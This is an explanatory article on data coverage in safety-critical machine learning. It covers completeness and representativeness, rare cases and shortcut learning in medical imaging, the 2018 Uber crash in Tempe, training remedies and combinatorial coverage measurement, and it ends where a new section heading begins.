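# Are machine-learning systems trained and tested on enough of the right cases before high-stakes deployment?

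## What does adequate data coverage mean?

Developers build a machine-learning system from examples, such as chest scans that radiologists have already read, instead of writing out the rules it follows. They run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its answers fit the examples. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, carmakers use them to find pedestrians in camera images, and aviation researchers are developing them for collision avoidance. An error in any of these jobs can injure or kill someone. How a system behaves in a given situation depends a great deal on whether its developers had examples of that situation when they built and tested it. Engineers use *coverage* to mean how much of the intended conditions of use a data set or set of tests includes.

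### What a test score measures

The algorithm adjusts numbers called the model's parameters, and a large model has millions or billions of them. It fits them to a set of examples called the *training data*. A formula called the loss function totals the model's errors on these examples, and the algorithm repeatedly changes the parameters to lower that total. A large model can come close to memorising its examples, so a low total is little evidence that it will perform well on new ones. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them as *test data* to estimate how the finished model performs. In its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of safety-related systems to make sure that the test data share no data point with the training data.

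Developers often get their test data by splitting one collection at random. The score then only estimates how often the model will be right on further examples of the same sort. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes a frequent problem in which a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital is installed at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. The test score from the university hospital may not hold there. A difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use is called a *distribution shift*, or *drift* if it develops over time after release.

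The other restriction lies in the word "average". Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes a model's probability of failure as a sum over all the inputs it might receive:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model answers input $x$ wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. Each input counts in proportion to its frequency, so a situation that makes up one input in a thousand can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. If ten images in a test set of 10,000 show such a situation, a model that is wrong on all ten and right on 99 percent of the others still scores 98.9 percent, and the failure would be hard to notice from that score. The sum also has no term for harm, so a missed pedestrian counts the same as a missed traffic cone.

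Machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, according to Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who sat on the National Academies committee (quoted in Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Developers can look for poor performance that the average hides by separately scoring each *subgroup*, a part of the data that shares a condition, such as night driving or one type of patient. This works only for subgroups that the test data contain and that somebody thought to separate.

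### Completeness and representativeness

To judge whether data cover enough, developers must first define the *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which they intend the system to work. Engineers call it the operational design domain, or ODD, a term from the car industry. One example from the National Academies is a driver-assistance system for freeways, in daytime, in good weather. EASA wants a more detailed definition that lists operating parameters such as altitude or time of day, the range and distribution of each, and any dependence of one on another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such dependence in cars, whose smallest possible turning radius depends on their speed. A *rare case* is a situation inside the operating domain that occurs so seldom that ordinary data collection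 yields few or no examples of it.

Coverage of the operating domain has two parts. Data are *complete* if they include every relevant condition and combination of conditions, and *representative* if conditions appear in the same proportions as in use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, treat the two as complementary, and a data set can easily have one without the other.

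Suppose a car's camera has to detect pedestrians by day and by night, in clear air and in fog. Two teams each collect 1,000 images. Team A records ordinary driving at random moments, and Team B stages an equal number of images for each combination of light and weather. The last column gives a finished model's error rate for each combination, which neither team knows beforehand.

| Condition | Share of images in use | Team A | Team B | Model's error rate |
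|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 84.9% | 850 | 250 | 1% |
| Day, fog | 5.0% | 50 | 250 | 2% |
| Night, clear | 10.0% | 100 | 250 | 4% |
| Night, fog | 0.1% | 0 | 250 | 60% |

Team A's set is about as representative as 1,000 images can be, but it is incomplete because it has no images of foggy nights. Team B's set is complete but very unrepresentative. Team A need not have been especially unlucky, since a random set of 1,000 images has a $0.999^{1000}$, or 37 percent, chance of containing no foggy nights. Checking one condition at a time would not expose the gap, because night images make up 10.0 percent of the set and 10.1 percent of images in use, and fog images make up 5.0 percent of the set and 5.1 percent in use.

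When both teams test the model, Team A measures an error rate of 1.35 percent, close to the true rate in use of 1.41 percent, but learns nothing about foggy nights. Team B finds that the model fails on 60 percent of foggy-night images, but it measures an overall error rate of 16.75 percent, about twelve times the true rate.

A limited dataset can't easily both match real use and contain enough rare cases. If it matches real use, it contains few rare cases, and adding more makes them overrepresented. A large enough dataset would have both properties, but Team A would have to collect 250,000 images from random driving to expect 250 of foggy nights, and the next combination on the list may be a hundred times rarer.

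Team B can partly correct its test results by multiplying each condition's error rate by its share in use and adding up the products, which again gives 1.41 percent. But it needs data like Team A's to know how often foggy nights occur. Training has no such easy correction. The National Academies committee describes engineering the training data scenario by scenario, so that the algorithm's performance in common conditions does not improve by getting worse in rare ones. The committee adds that developers still have to calibrate the model's uncertainty estimates against the conditions they assume it will meet after deployment. One project may therefore need both an enriched dataset and one that mirrors conditions in use.

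EASA asks developers to consider both completeness and representativeness in their training, test and validation data. Validation data is used to choose settings such as the number of layers in a network. The methods EASA suggests include dividing the domain into cells and counting the data points in each to assess completeness, and using statistical tests of fit to assess representativeness. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency also requires evidence that the operating domain contains no safety gaps.

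Stefani and colleagues put the two checks in a fixed order. Developers first compare the distribution of each parameter with its target and add data where it falls short. They check the combinations only afterwards, because the added data change the mix. However, the effect of filling missing combinations on representativeness seems to be the bigger problem. If Team A added 250 staged foggy nights to its thousand images, they would make up a fifth of the set, although foggy nights are only one in a thousand on the road. Added data can't undo completeness in the same way, at least on a plain count, because new images never reduce the number of images of any combination. The procedure requires developers to repeat the process when either check fails, and with a fixed budget and rare enough combinations they could be repeating it for a long time.

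In the same procedure, developers take the target proportions from real-world data if they have any, otherwise from simulations, then from physical assumptions, and as a last resort from expert knowledge or existing standards. If an expert's estimate is wrong, a data set can match it perfectly and still be a poor match for the actual roads.

### When coverage is adequate

Neither property has a natural threshold. EASA calls a data set complete if it "sufficiently" covers the operating domain, and the developer defines that word in the project's data requirements. Adequacy is therefore a judgement that depends on the stated use, the error rate people will tolerate in that use, and the harm an error does. Team A's thousand images might be enough for software that sorts holiday videos, but they would not be enough for software that applies the brakes.

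Safety engineers already think about machinery this way. The National Academies committee defines risk by both the frequency and severity of harm, and considers a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level depends on context. It differs for the same aircraft in commercial and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than an airline could today. The committee expects engineers, companies, regulators and the public to decide that level together, so no statistic computed from the data alone can show that coverage is adequate.

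Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers tolerate very different error rates. The National Academies committee compares the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading model on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, with an error rate of one in a billion ($10^{-9}$), which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, made the same comparison in Frueh's account, saying that people in machine learning "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent". An error rate of 3 percent is thirty million times one in a billion. The 97.0 percent figure comes from a 2019 paper and may understate current models, but even 99.9 percent accuracy would leave a factor of a million. In the committee's view, existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap by themselves, so designers have to build a safer system around an unreliable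 component, for example by adding radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) for when the camera fails.

The comparison is rough because an ImageNet score measures errors per image, while aviation targets limit failures per flight or per flight hour. The aviation targets also vary with the severity of the failure. Pai cites a limit of one in a thousand per flight hour for failures with minor effects, a million times higher than one in a billion.

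Pai's worked example is a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. With an average of two signs per flight, the safety target is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or roughly one missed sign in 5,000, and the model gets twelve images of each sign. Suppose, to simplify, that it misses the sign in 3 percent of images and that a single sighting is enough to trigger the warning. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a sign in all twelve images is negligible, at $0.03^{12}$. But if the misses share a cause, such as snow on the sign, the model may miss the same sign in every image. In the extreme case, it misses 3 percent of signs entirely, which is 150 times the target. Covering such rare cases in the data therefore matters more than raising average accuracy by another point.

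### Cases that go missing

After an accident, people tend to say that the case "wasn't in the data", a phrase used for three different faults, each needing its own fix.

A model may make errors on cases missing from its training data, and the National Academies committee lists such gaps among the reasons object detectors reach wrong decisions. The model may still handle a missing case correctly. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on foggy days and clear nights might detect pedestrians on a foggy night. If the test data include the missing case, developers see the errors before release and can collect more training examples, so a gap in the training data alone is the easiest fault to fix.

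When a case is missing from testing, nobody has measured how well the model handles it. The model may still handle it well, for example if it trained on thousands of foggy nights but was never tested on one. The dangerous situation is a case missing from both training and testing. Randomly splitting one collection of data makes this likely, because both parts inherit the same gaps. The National Academies committee wants a separate team to write its own data requirements for testing and collect its own data.

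A case can also be missing because nobody listed it. The table above has rows for light and fog but none for road salt on the lens. A completeness check counts only the listed combinations, so Team B would pass with every cell full. EASA calls such an input a *novelty*, meaning that it falls inside the operating domain as written but would fall outside if the domain's description included one more parameter. An edge case, by contrast, is rare on one listed parameter, and a corner case is rare on at least two, like fog at night. Developers can use the list to search for edge and corner cases, but not for novelties.

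It is hard to know in advance whether a list of operating conditions is complete. Christensen and colleagues say that descriptions of the operating domain are often incomplete for complex real-world systems, and they propose deriving the domain from recorded data instead of writing it by hand. Conditions far from anything in the records then fall outside the domain, which is more honest than claiming to cover them. But somebody still chooses what to record, and if the log leaves out salt on the lens, the domain will too. The National Academies committee suggests having several teams write the requirements independently and treating agreement among them as a good sign. Teams with the same training may share the same blind spots, however, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The committee also wants each component to have a detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs.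 Such a detector can miss a new object if what makes it different is a feature that never varied in the training data. The committee concludes that nobody can check before deployment whether the training data varied in all the ways that matter.

Developers must then look for unlisted cases in live operation. In a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode or shadow deployment, they run the system on live inputs without letting its outputs affect anything. In a *staged release*, they widen its use in steps, each conditional on the results of the previous one. If an unlisted case is found only after that, the manufacturer may have to issue a *recall*, a formal correction of a product already in use, which for software may be just an update.

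## Why do thinly covered cases lead to errors a person would not make?

A training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on a given example. The resulting list of numbers is the *gradient*. The algorithm averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. If a situation makes up one example in a million and each batch holds 1,000 examples, only about one batch in 1,000 includes it. Even in that batch, its gradient is one of 1,000 being averaged, and later batches can easily undo its effect on the parameters.

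### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, turn this problem into a theorem. They treat the batch average as a noisy estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over everything the model could meet. Let $Y$ be the gradient from one randomly drawn example $X$. Some examples belong to a rare, safety-critical set $B$, which has probability $p$, and all others belong to a common set $A$. The theorem compares the usual estimate from $n$ examples with one that counts only the rare examples:

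$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \qquad\qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\mathbf{1}_B(X_i)$$

Liu and Feng first assume that the gradients of common examples cancel out on average, $E[Y\,\mathbf{1}_A(X)] = 0$, so that common examples add noise and nothing else. Both estimates are then correct on average, and the usual one has at least as much variance. They also assume that the size of a gradient has nothing to do with whether the example is rare, or $E[Y_k^2\,\mathbf{1}_B(X)] = p\,E[Y_k^2]$ for every parameter $k$. It then follows that

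$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu}_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_k)$$

Per example, the rare-only estimate has variance $p\,E[Y_k^2] - \mu_k^2$. This is at most $p\,(E[Y_k^2] - \mu_k^2)$, which is $p$ times the variance of the usual estimate. For a probability of one in a million, the usual estimate therefore has at least a million times the variance. Liu and Feng say that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, which they define as $r = -\log_{10} p$. Since $10^r = 1/p$, this only means that a case ten times rarer makes the ratio of the variances ten times larger.

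Suppose each common example pushes a single parameter up or down by 1 at random, while each rare example, one in a million, pushes it up by 1. The true gradient is then one millionth. The usual average needs about a trillion examples before its typical noise shrinks to that size. The rare-only average needs about a million, enough to include one rare example on average. Ignoring the common examples removes their noise, but someone still has to find the rare ones.

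Liu and Feng write that both of the theorem's conditions are "primarily for the theoretical analysis to be clean" and not strictly necessary in practice. They have in mind a network that steers background traffic into dangerous manoeuvres around a car under test, which learns nothing from an uneventful stretch of road. The theorem seems to fit a pedestrian detector less well. Early in training, the detector learns a lot from common images, so their gradients don't cancel. Later the gradients roughly cancel, but by then a rare image that the model gets wrong probably produces a much larger gradient than a common one that it gets right. If that gradient were ten times as large, the ratio would fall from a million to about 10,000. That is still a severe handicap, but the million is best taken as an illustration of scale.

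An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), mentions that medical diagnosis and aerospace have the same problem. Liu and Feng also point out that the problem gets worse as driving systems improve, because a safer system gets into fewer dangerous situations it could learn from.

### Shortcuts

The theorem explains why training barely corrects a model on rare cases. Its behavior there depends on the rule it learned from common cases, which may be quite different from the one its developers wanted. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails in more challenging conditions. In their simplest example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. All the training stars are at the top right or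 bottom left, and all the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network learns to use position and ignore shape, so it does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when position no longer distinguishes stars from moons.

Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, because either rule gave the right answer every time. The data lacked a combination, such as a star at the top left, just as Team A's images lacked foggy nights. A test set split off at random lacks it too. Geirhos and colleagues give a more natural example, in which image models often fail to recognise cows on a beach because nearly all the cows in training stood on grass. They also say that much larger datasets do not remove such opportunities to learn the wrong rule.

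The best-known medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

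A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The difference in pneumonia rates can explain why the combined score was well above both of its parts. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2 percent of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without checking for signs of disease, would score 0.861. The hospital was also easy to recognise, and a separate model identified it correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from each of the two.

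Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by experiment. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the models did better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals than a model trained on equal rates, but they did not do better on the Indiana X-rays. This is stronger evidence than the raw scores, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and models trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays than on X-rays from their own hospital. The pooled data would have passed a completeness check, since both hospitals supplied X-rays with and without pneumonia.

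### Weak subgroups behind a good average

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) looked for subgroups that nobody had labelled. One of their models detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Doctors have already diagnosed and treated the patients with drains, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed it, whose untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

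Rarity was only one of several reasons models did poorly on some subgroups, so counting examples gives only a rough idea of where a model will be weak. In hip X-rays, a model found 98.1 percent of all fractures but only 91.1 percent of cervical fractures, which made up 13 percent of the total, and 90.0 percent of subtle fractures, which made up 6 percent. Yet it found 95.7 percent of subtrochanteric fractures, which were even rarer. In a set of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the model did best on images with metal hardware (AUC 0.98), which is easy to see, although these were only 11 percent of the abnormal images. It did far worse on degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76), which appeared in 43 percent of them but is subtle, and the original labels had missed 40 percent of it.

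Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, but this finds only the ones they think of. They can also look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook the rarest subgroups. The third way is to have an algorithm cluster the images by the model's internal representation of them, then have experts compare the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 84 percent of cases in the low-error cluster and 17 percent in the high-error one, a difference a reviewer would easily notice. On the limb X-rays, the clusters barely separated the subgroups.

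### Newer medical models

All of these models are old by the field's standards. Many newer ones learn from pairs of images and written reports, as CLIP does. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) evaluated six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, and all six did worse on X-rays without chest drains. Large general-purpose models that accept images pick up similar cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that when one such model was asked to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the concepts it relied on most. Images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads activated that concept most strongly.

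*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one disease to a normal chest X-ray and checked whether a model's predictions for other diseases changed. They changed in all four models tested. In Ark+, the less affected of two *foundation models* (large models pre-trained for many tasks), adding a lung mass still raised the predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of that rise may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart even when not prompted to, but an enlarged heart can hardly explain so large a rise for every other disease.

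In the most recent study, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal representation of one of the six CLIP-based models. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of 0.028, compared with the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. The two gaps may not be comparable, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain. If they scored each group against its own negatives, drains could not help the model tell sick from healthy within either group, and a small gap would be weak evidence that the model ignores them. Many of the drain labels also came from another model, and three of five images inspected by eye showed a drain despite a "no drain" label. The classifier was overconfident, and Pedersen and colleagues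 still see signs of a shortcut in the way its confidence rises in the later layers.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can also contain information about the hospital without using it to diagnose. To find out whether a model uses such a cue, researchers have to change the cue, leave the medical content alone, and see whether the prediction changes. Cooke and colleagues came close to doing this. A score gap between subgroups is only indirect evidence. On balance, newer and larger models still rely on shortcuts, though it remains hard to measure how much each one depends on them.

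### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so the system had no trouble detecting that something was there. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, describes how the software interpreted her.

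| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |

Until then, the software had not predicted that she would enter the car's path. It identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

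The changing classifications look like a coverage problem. Pedestrians and bicycles are both common, but a person walking a bicycle across a wide road at night is unusual. Pedestrians were not especially rare on that stretch of road. The city later counted 66 there in one day, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number, and about 16,800 vehicles a day drove north on it. Sensor limits or the way the software merged its sensor data could also have contributed to the changing classifications.

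Wrong labels alone would not have made the car hit her. The software also stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the classification changed, so each new label made her a new object with no history of movement, although the car had been tracking her for seconds. That was a design choice, and so was assigning no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In this crash the missing goal probably mattered less than the lost history, because the crosswalk rule applied to pedestrians, and the classifications that NTSB lists are vehicle, unknown object and bicyclist.

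Uber's engineers had also limited the car's braking. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in deceleration, the software held back its braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. By simple arithmetic, a car at 45 mph that brakes within those limits needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 2.1 seconds at full speed. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would therefore have let the car stop without emergency braking.

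More images of people with bicycles might have made the classifications more consistent, but they would not have changed any of these rules. The two kinds of fault are linked, though, because the engineers added the one-second delay to compensate for weak perception. Uber told NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay then left less time to recover when perception failed.

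### Would a person have done better?

An attentive driver would probably have recognised a woman pushing a bicycle, and would not have forgotten which way she was walking. But the car's human operator, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Software does not get distracted in this way, but her lapse was as deadly as the software's errors.

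Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. That figure leaves out the many years a learner has already spent looking at pedestrians, bicycles and fog, but it does show that people need few examples of a particular danger if they already understand what is in front of them. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that people in unfamiliar situations often sense that something is wrong and slow down while they work it out. Machine-learning models tend to be overconfident in these situations.

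He also describes how ordinary objects can change meaning in combination. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a stop sign on a fixed pole, a driver lets the pedestrian cross and then goes, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the driver waits until the worker turns it around. A training set can contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs and still have too few examples of that difference.

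People and animals also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, until researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. People recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, but removing the surroundings reduces their accuracy much less than it reduces a model's.

None of this measures how often models fail where people succeed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe it as well known that models make "mistakes that humans never would", but their experiments compare models with labels, not with radiologists reading the same images. Equal error rates would not show that models and people make the same mistakes, because two readers who each miss five patients in a hundred may miss the same five patients or five different ones each. A doctor who checks the model's work adds real protection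 if the two miss different patients, but almost none if they miss the same ones. Researchers can tell which is happening only by giving both the same cases and comparing their answers case by case. People and models might well struggle with many of the same images of subtle hip fractures, but missing a collapsed lung because there is no tube in the picture seems a much less human mistake.

### Remedies in training

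Developers can count rare examples more heavily in the loss, which is called *reweighting*, or show them to the model more often. According to Liu and Feng, these rebalancing methods usually work for imbalances below about a thousand to one, while safety-critical perception in driving often has imbalances of more than a million to one. The methods break down at that scale because the model can memorise the few rare examples it has. If the only foggy night in a million images gets a weight of a million, it counts as much as all the other images together, and the model can memorise it without learning anything about other foggy nights.

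Some methods choose the examples automatically. In *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019), developers ran each batch through a driving network and then updated its parameters using only the samples with the highest losses. The network improved significantly on rare events but lost some performance in common driving. Nobody has to label the rare cases, but samples with wrong labels also have high losses. Pedersen and colleagues found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases in a public chest X-ray dataset, and a method that concentrates on large errors would train on such an image repeatedly.

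Other methods train for the subgroup on which the model does worst, so they need labels showing which subgroup each example belongs to. Newer variants need fewer labels, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that these methods typically assume some way of identifying the subgroups, which hospitals may not have if their records lack the relevant details. The National Academies committee sees the same limit with shortcuts. Developers who anticipate a misleading correlation can arrange the training data to break it, for example by adding untreated pneumothorax cases without drains. But the committee lists practical methods of preventing, or at least detecting, unanticipated shortcuts as an open research problem.

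Developers can also try to delete a cue from the model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports trying this on UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. That small loss is acceptable if the hospital is irrelevant. But if patients at one hospital are sicker than those at another, removing every trace of the hospital can also remove useful medical information.

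Reweighting cannot help with cases that are not in the data, so somebody has to find them. A fleet of cars that records a million scenes a day will meet a one-in-a-million case about once a day and have about a thousand examples after three years, but they are hard to recognise among a billion others. Tesla has proposed comparing what the human driver does with what the software would have done, and saving the moments when they differ. Liu and Feng say the literature gives no details of how well this works. Hospitals could search their archives in a similar way, using error reviews or clusters like those of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Simply adding data from another hospital can backfire if the disease is much more common there, as the pneumonia study showed.

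Researchers disagree about whether such a search can ever finish. Liu and Feng think the difficulty comes from the low probability of rare events in a very complex environment, and that the shape of their distribution is not essential. Koopman puts more weight on the shape. He expects a *heavy tail*, meaning a huge number of different rare situations that are each very unlikely but together make up a large risk. If he is right, finding and fixing any one of them removes only a small part of the danger. He adds that training on a known rare case may not fix it, and cites the trouble Waymo's driverless cars have had with school buses. He speculates that this is because bad behaviour is harder to train away when a single model handles everything from camera image to steering.

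Synthetic examples avoid the search if someone can describe the missing case. Cooke and colleagues also used their generator this way, training a model on real NIH X-rays and copies altered to add one disease each. Its AUC was 3 to 19 percent higher than that of a model trained only on the real X-rays, both on NIH images and on MIMIC-CXR, another public collection. On two outside collections, it was 1 to 11 percent higher for five of the six diseases. The outside results matter more because the generator had learned from MIMIC-CXR. Models trained on much larger sets of real X-rays still did better on outside data.

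Radiologists judged 93 percent of the generator's images realistic, but the set they saw included no real X-rays for comparison. When the researchers asked for lung nodules, the generator added them only 70 percent of the time. For emphysema the figure was 76 percent, and the researchers dropped both from the rest of the study. Because each altered X-ray had just one added disease, the new training data lacked combinations of diseases. The model trained on this data tended to underestimate the chance of a second disease once it had found a first.

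## How is the range of situations in a data set measured?

Developers have to know which examples are missing before they can collect or generate them. With two conditions, such as light and weather, a small table is enough. With twenty, they need a systematic way to count combinations, and the usual one is *combinatorial coverage*. It comes from software testing, where engineers have long had to choose a manageable number of tests for programs with too many possible settings to try them all.

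### Counting combinations

Developers first list the factors that might affect the model and divide each into a few values. They cut continuous factors, such as distance, into ranges. For a pedestrian detector, the list might look like this:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog |
| Road | City street, country road, motorway |
| Pedestrian | Adult, child, person pushing a bicycle |
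| Distance | Near, medium, far |

Five factors with three values each have $3^5 = 243$ full combinations, with one value of each factor per image. A team might collect all of those, but twenty such factors would have about 3.5 billion, so developers usually count combinations of only a few factors. Five factors form ten pairs, each with nine combinations of values, such as night with fog, which makes 90 pairs of values. They also form ten triples, each with 27 combinations, which makes 270 triples of values. For $k$ factors with $v$ values each, the number of combinations of $t$ values is $\binom{k}{t}v^t$.

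The developers then go through the data and note which combinations occur. If $D^t$ is the set of $t$-value combinations in a data set $D$, and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones, the coverage is

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

A data set with 81 of the 90 pairs scores 90 percent. By the same measure, Team A's thousand images in the earlier example cover three of the four pairs of light and weather, or 75 percent.

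A data set that covers 90 percent of the pairs can still lack many larger combinations. When a pair is missing, so are the nine triples and 27 full combinations that contain it. If a data set has no foggy nights, for example, it has no foggy nights on motorways and no foggy nights with children. Nine missing pairs can rule out as many as 81 triples, in which case the data set covers at most 70 percent of the triples. Even covering every pair leaves most larger combinations out if the data set is small. Eleven well-chosen images are enough to include all 90 pairs, but they contain at most 110 of the 270 triples and 11 of the 243 full combinations.

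The gaps may also be concentrated in one set of factors. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with four two-valued factors. The tests cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79 percent, but for one pair of factors they cover only two of the four. The draft recommends paying particular attention to the lowest coverage for any one set of factors.

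The score also falls by the same amount for each missing pair, whether the animals it describes are rare or common. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a toy data set of an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, with three factors, which are whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. The data set covers 10 of the 12 possible pairs of factor values. One missing pair is an animal with hair that does not bear live young, such as a platypus. The other is an ocean animal that does not bear live young, such as most marine fish.

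### Why engineers count pairs

The case for checking combinations of no more than two or three factors comes from ordinary software. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a series of studies found that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. Some accidents with automated vehicles seem to fit this pattern. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues cite a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky (two factors), and sensors that missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain, the car's angle and the direction of the sun (three). These are selected examples, so they don't show what share of such accidents involves only two factors.

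Experienced engineers miss many combinations when they don't count the ones their tests cover. NIST's tool found missing pairs in a set of nearly 7,500 tests that engineers had written by judgement for a NASA spacecraft. Engineers' handwritten tests at Bombardier Transportation, a train maker, covered 78.6 percent of pairs on average, 57 percent of triples and 13 percent of six-way combinations.

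A conventional program usually fails every time it gets the same bad combination, so one test can expose the fault. But a machine-learning model learns from repeated examples, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one occurrence of a combination may not be enough to influence it. The coverage score rises as much from one image of a foggy night as from a thousand, so they measured how often each combination occurred. In their pilot study, which used several classical learning algorithms on one public data set, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect. These results give little support for replacing "at least once" with any particular minimum.

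### Impossible combinations and fine divisions

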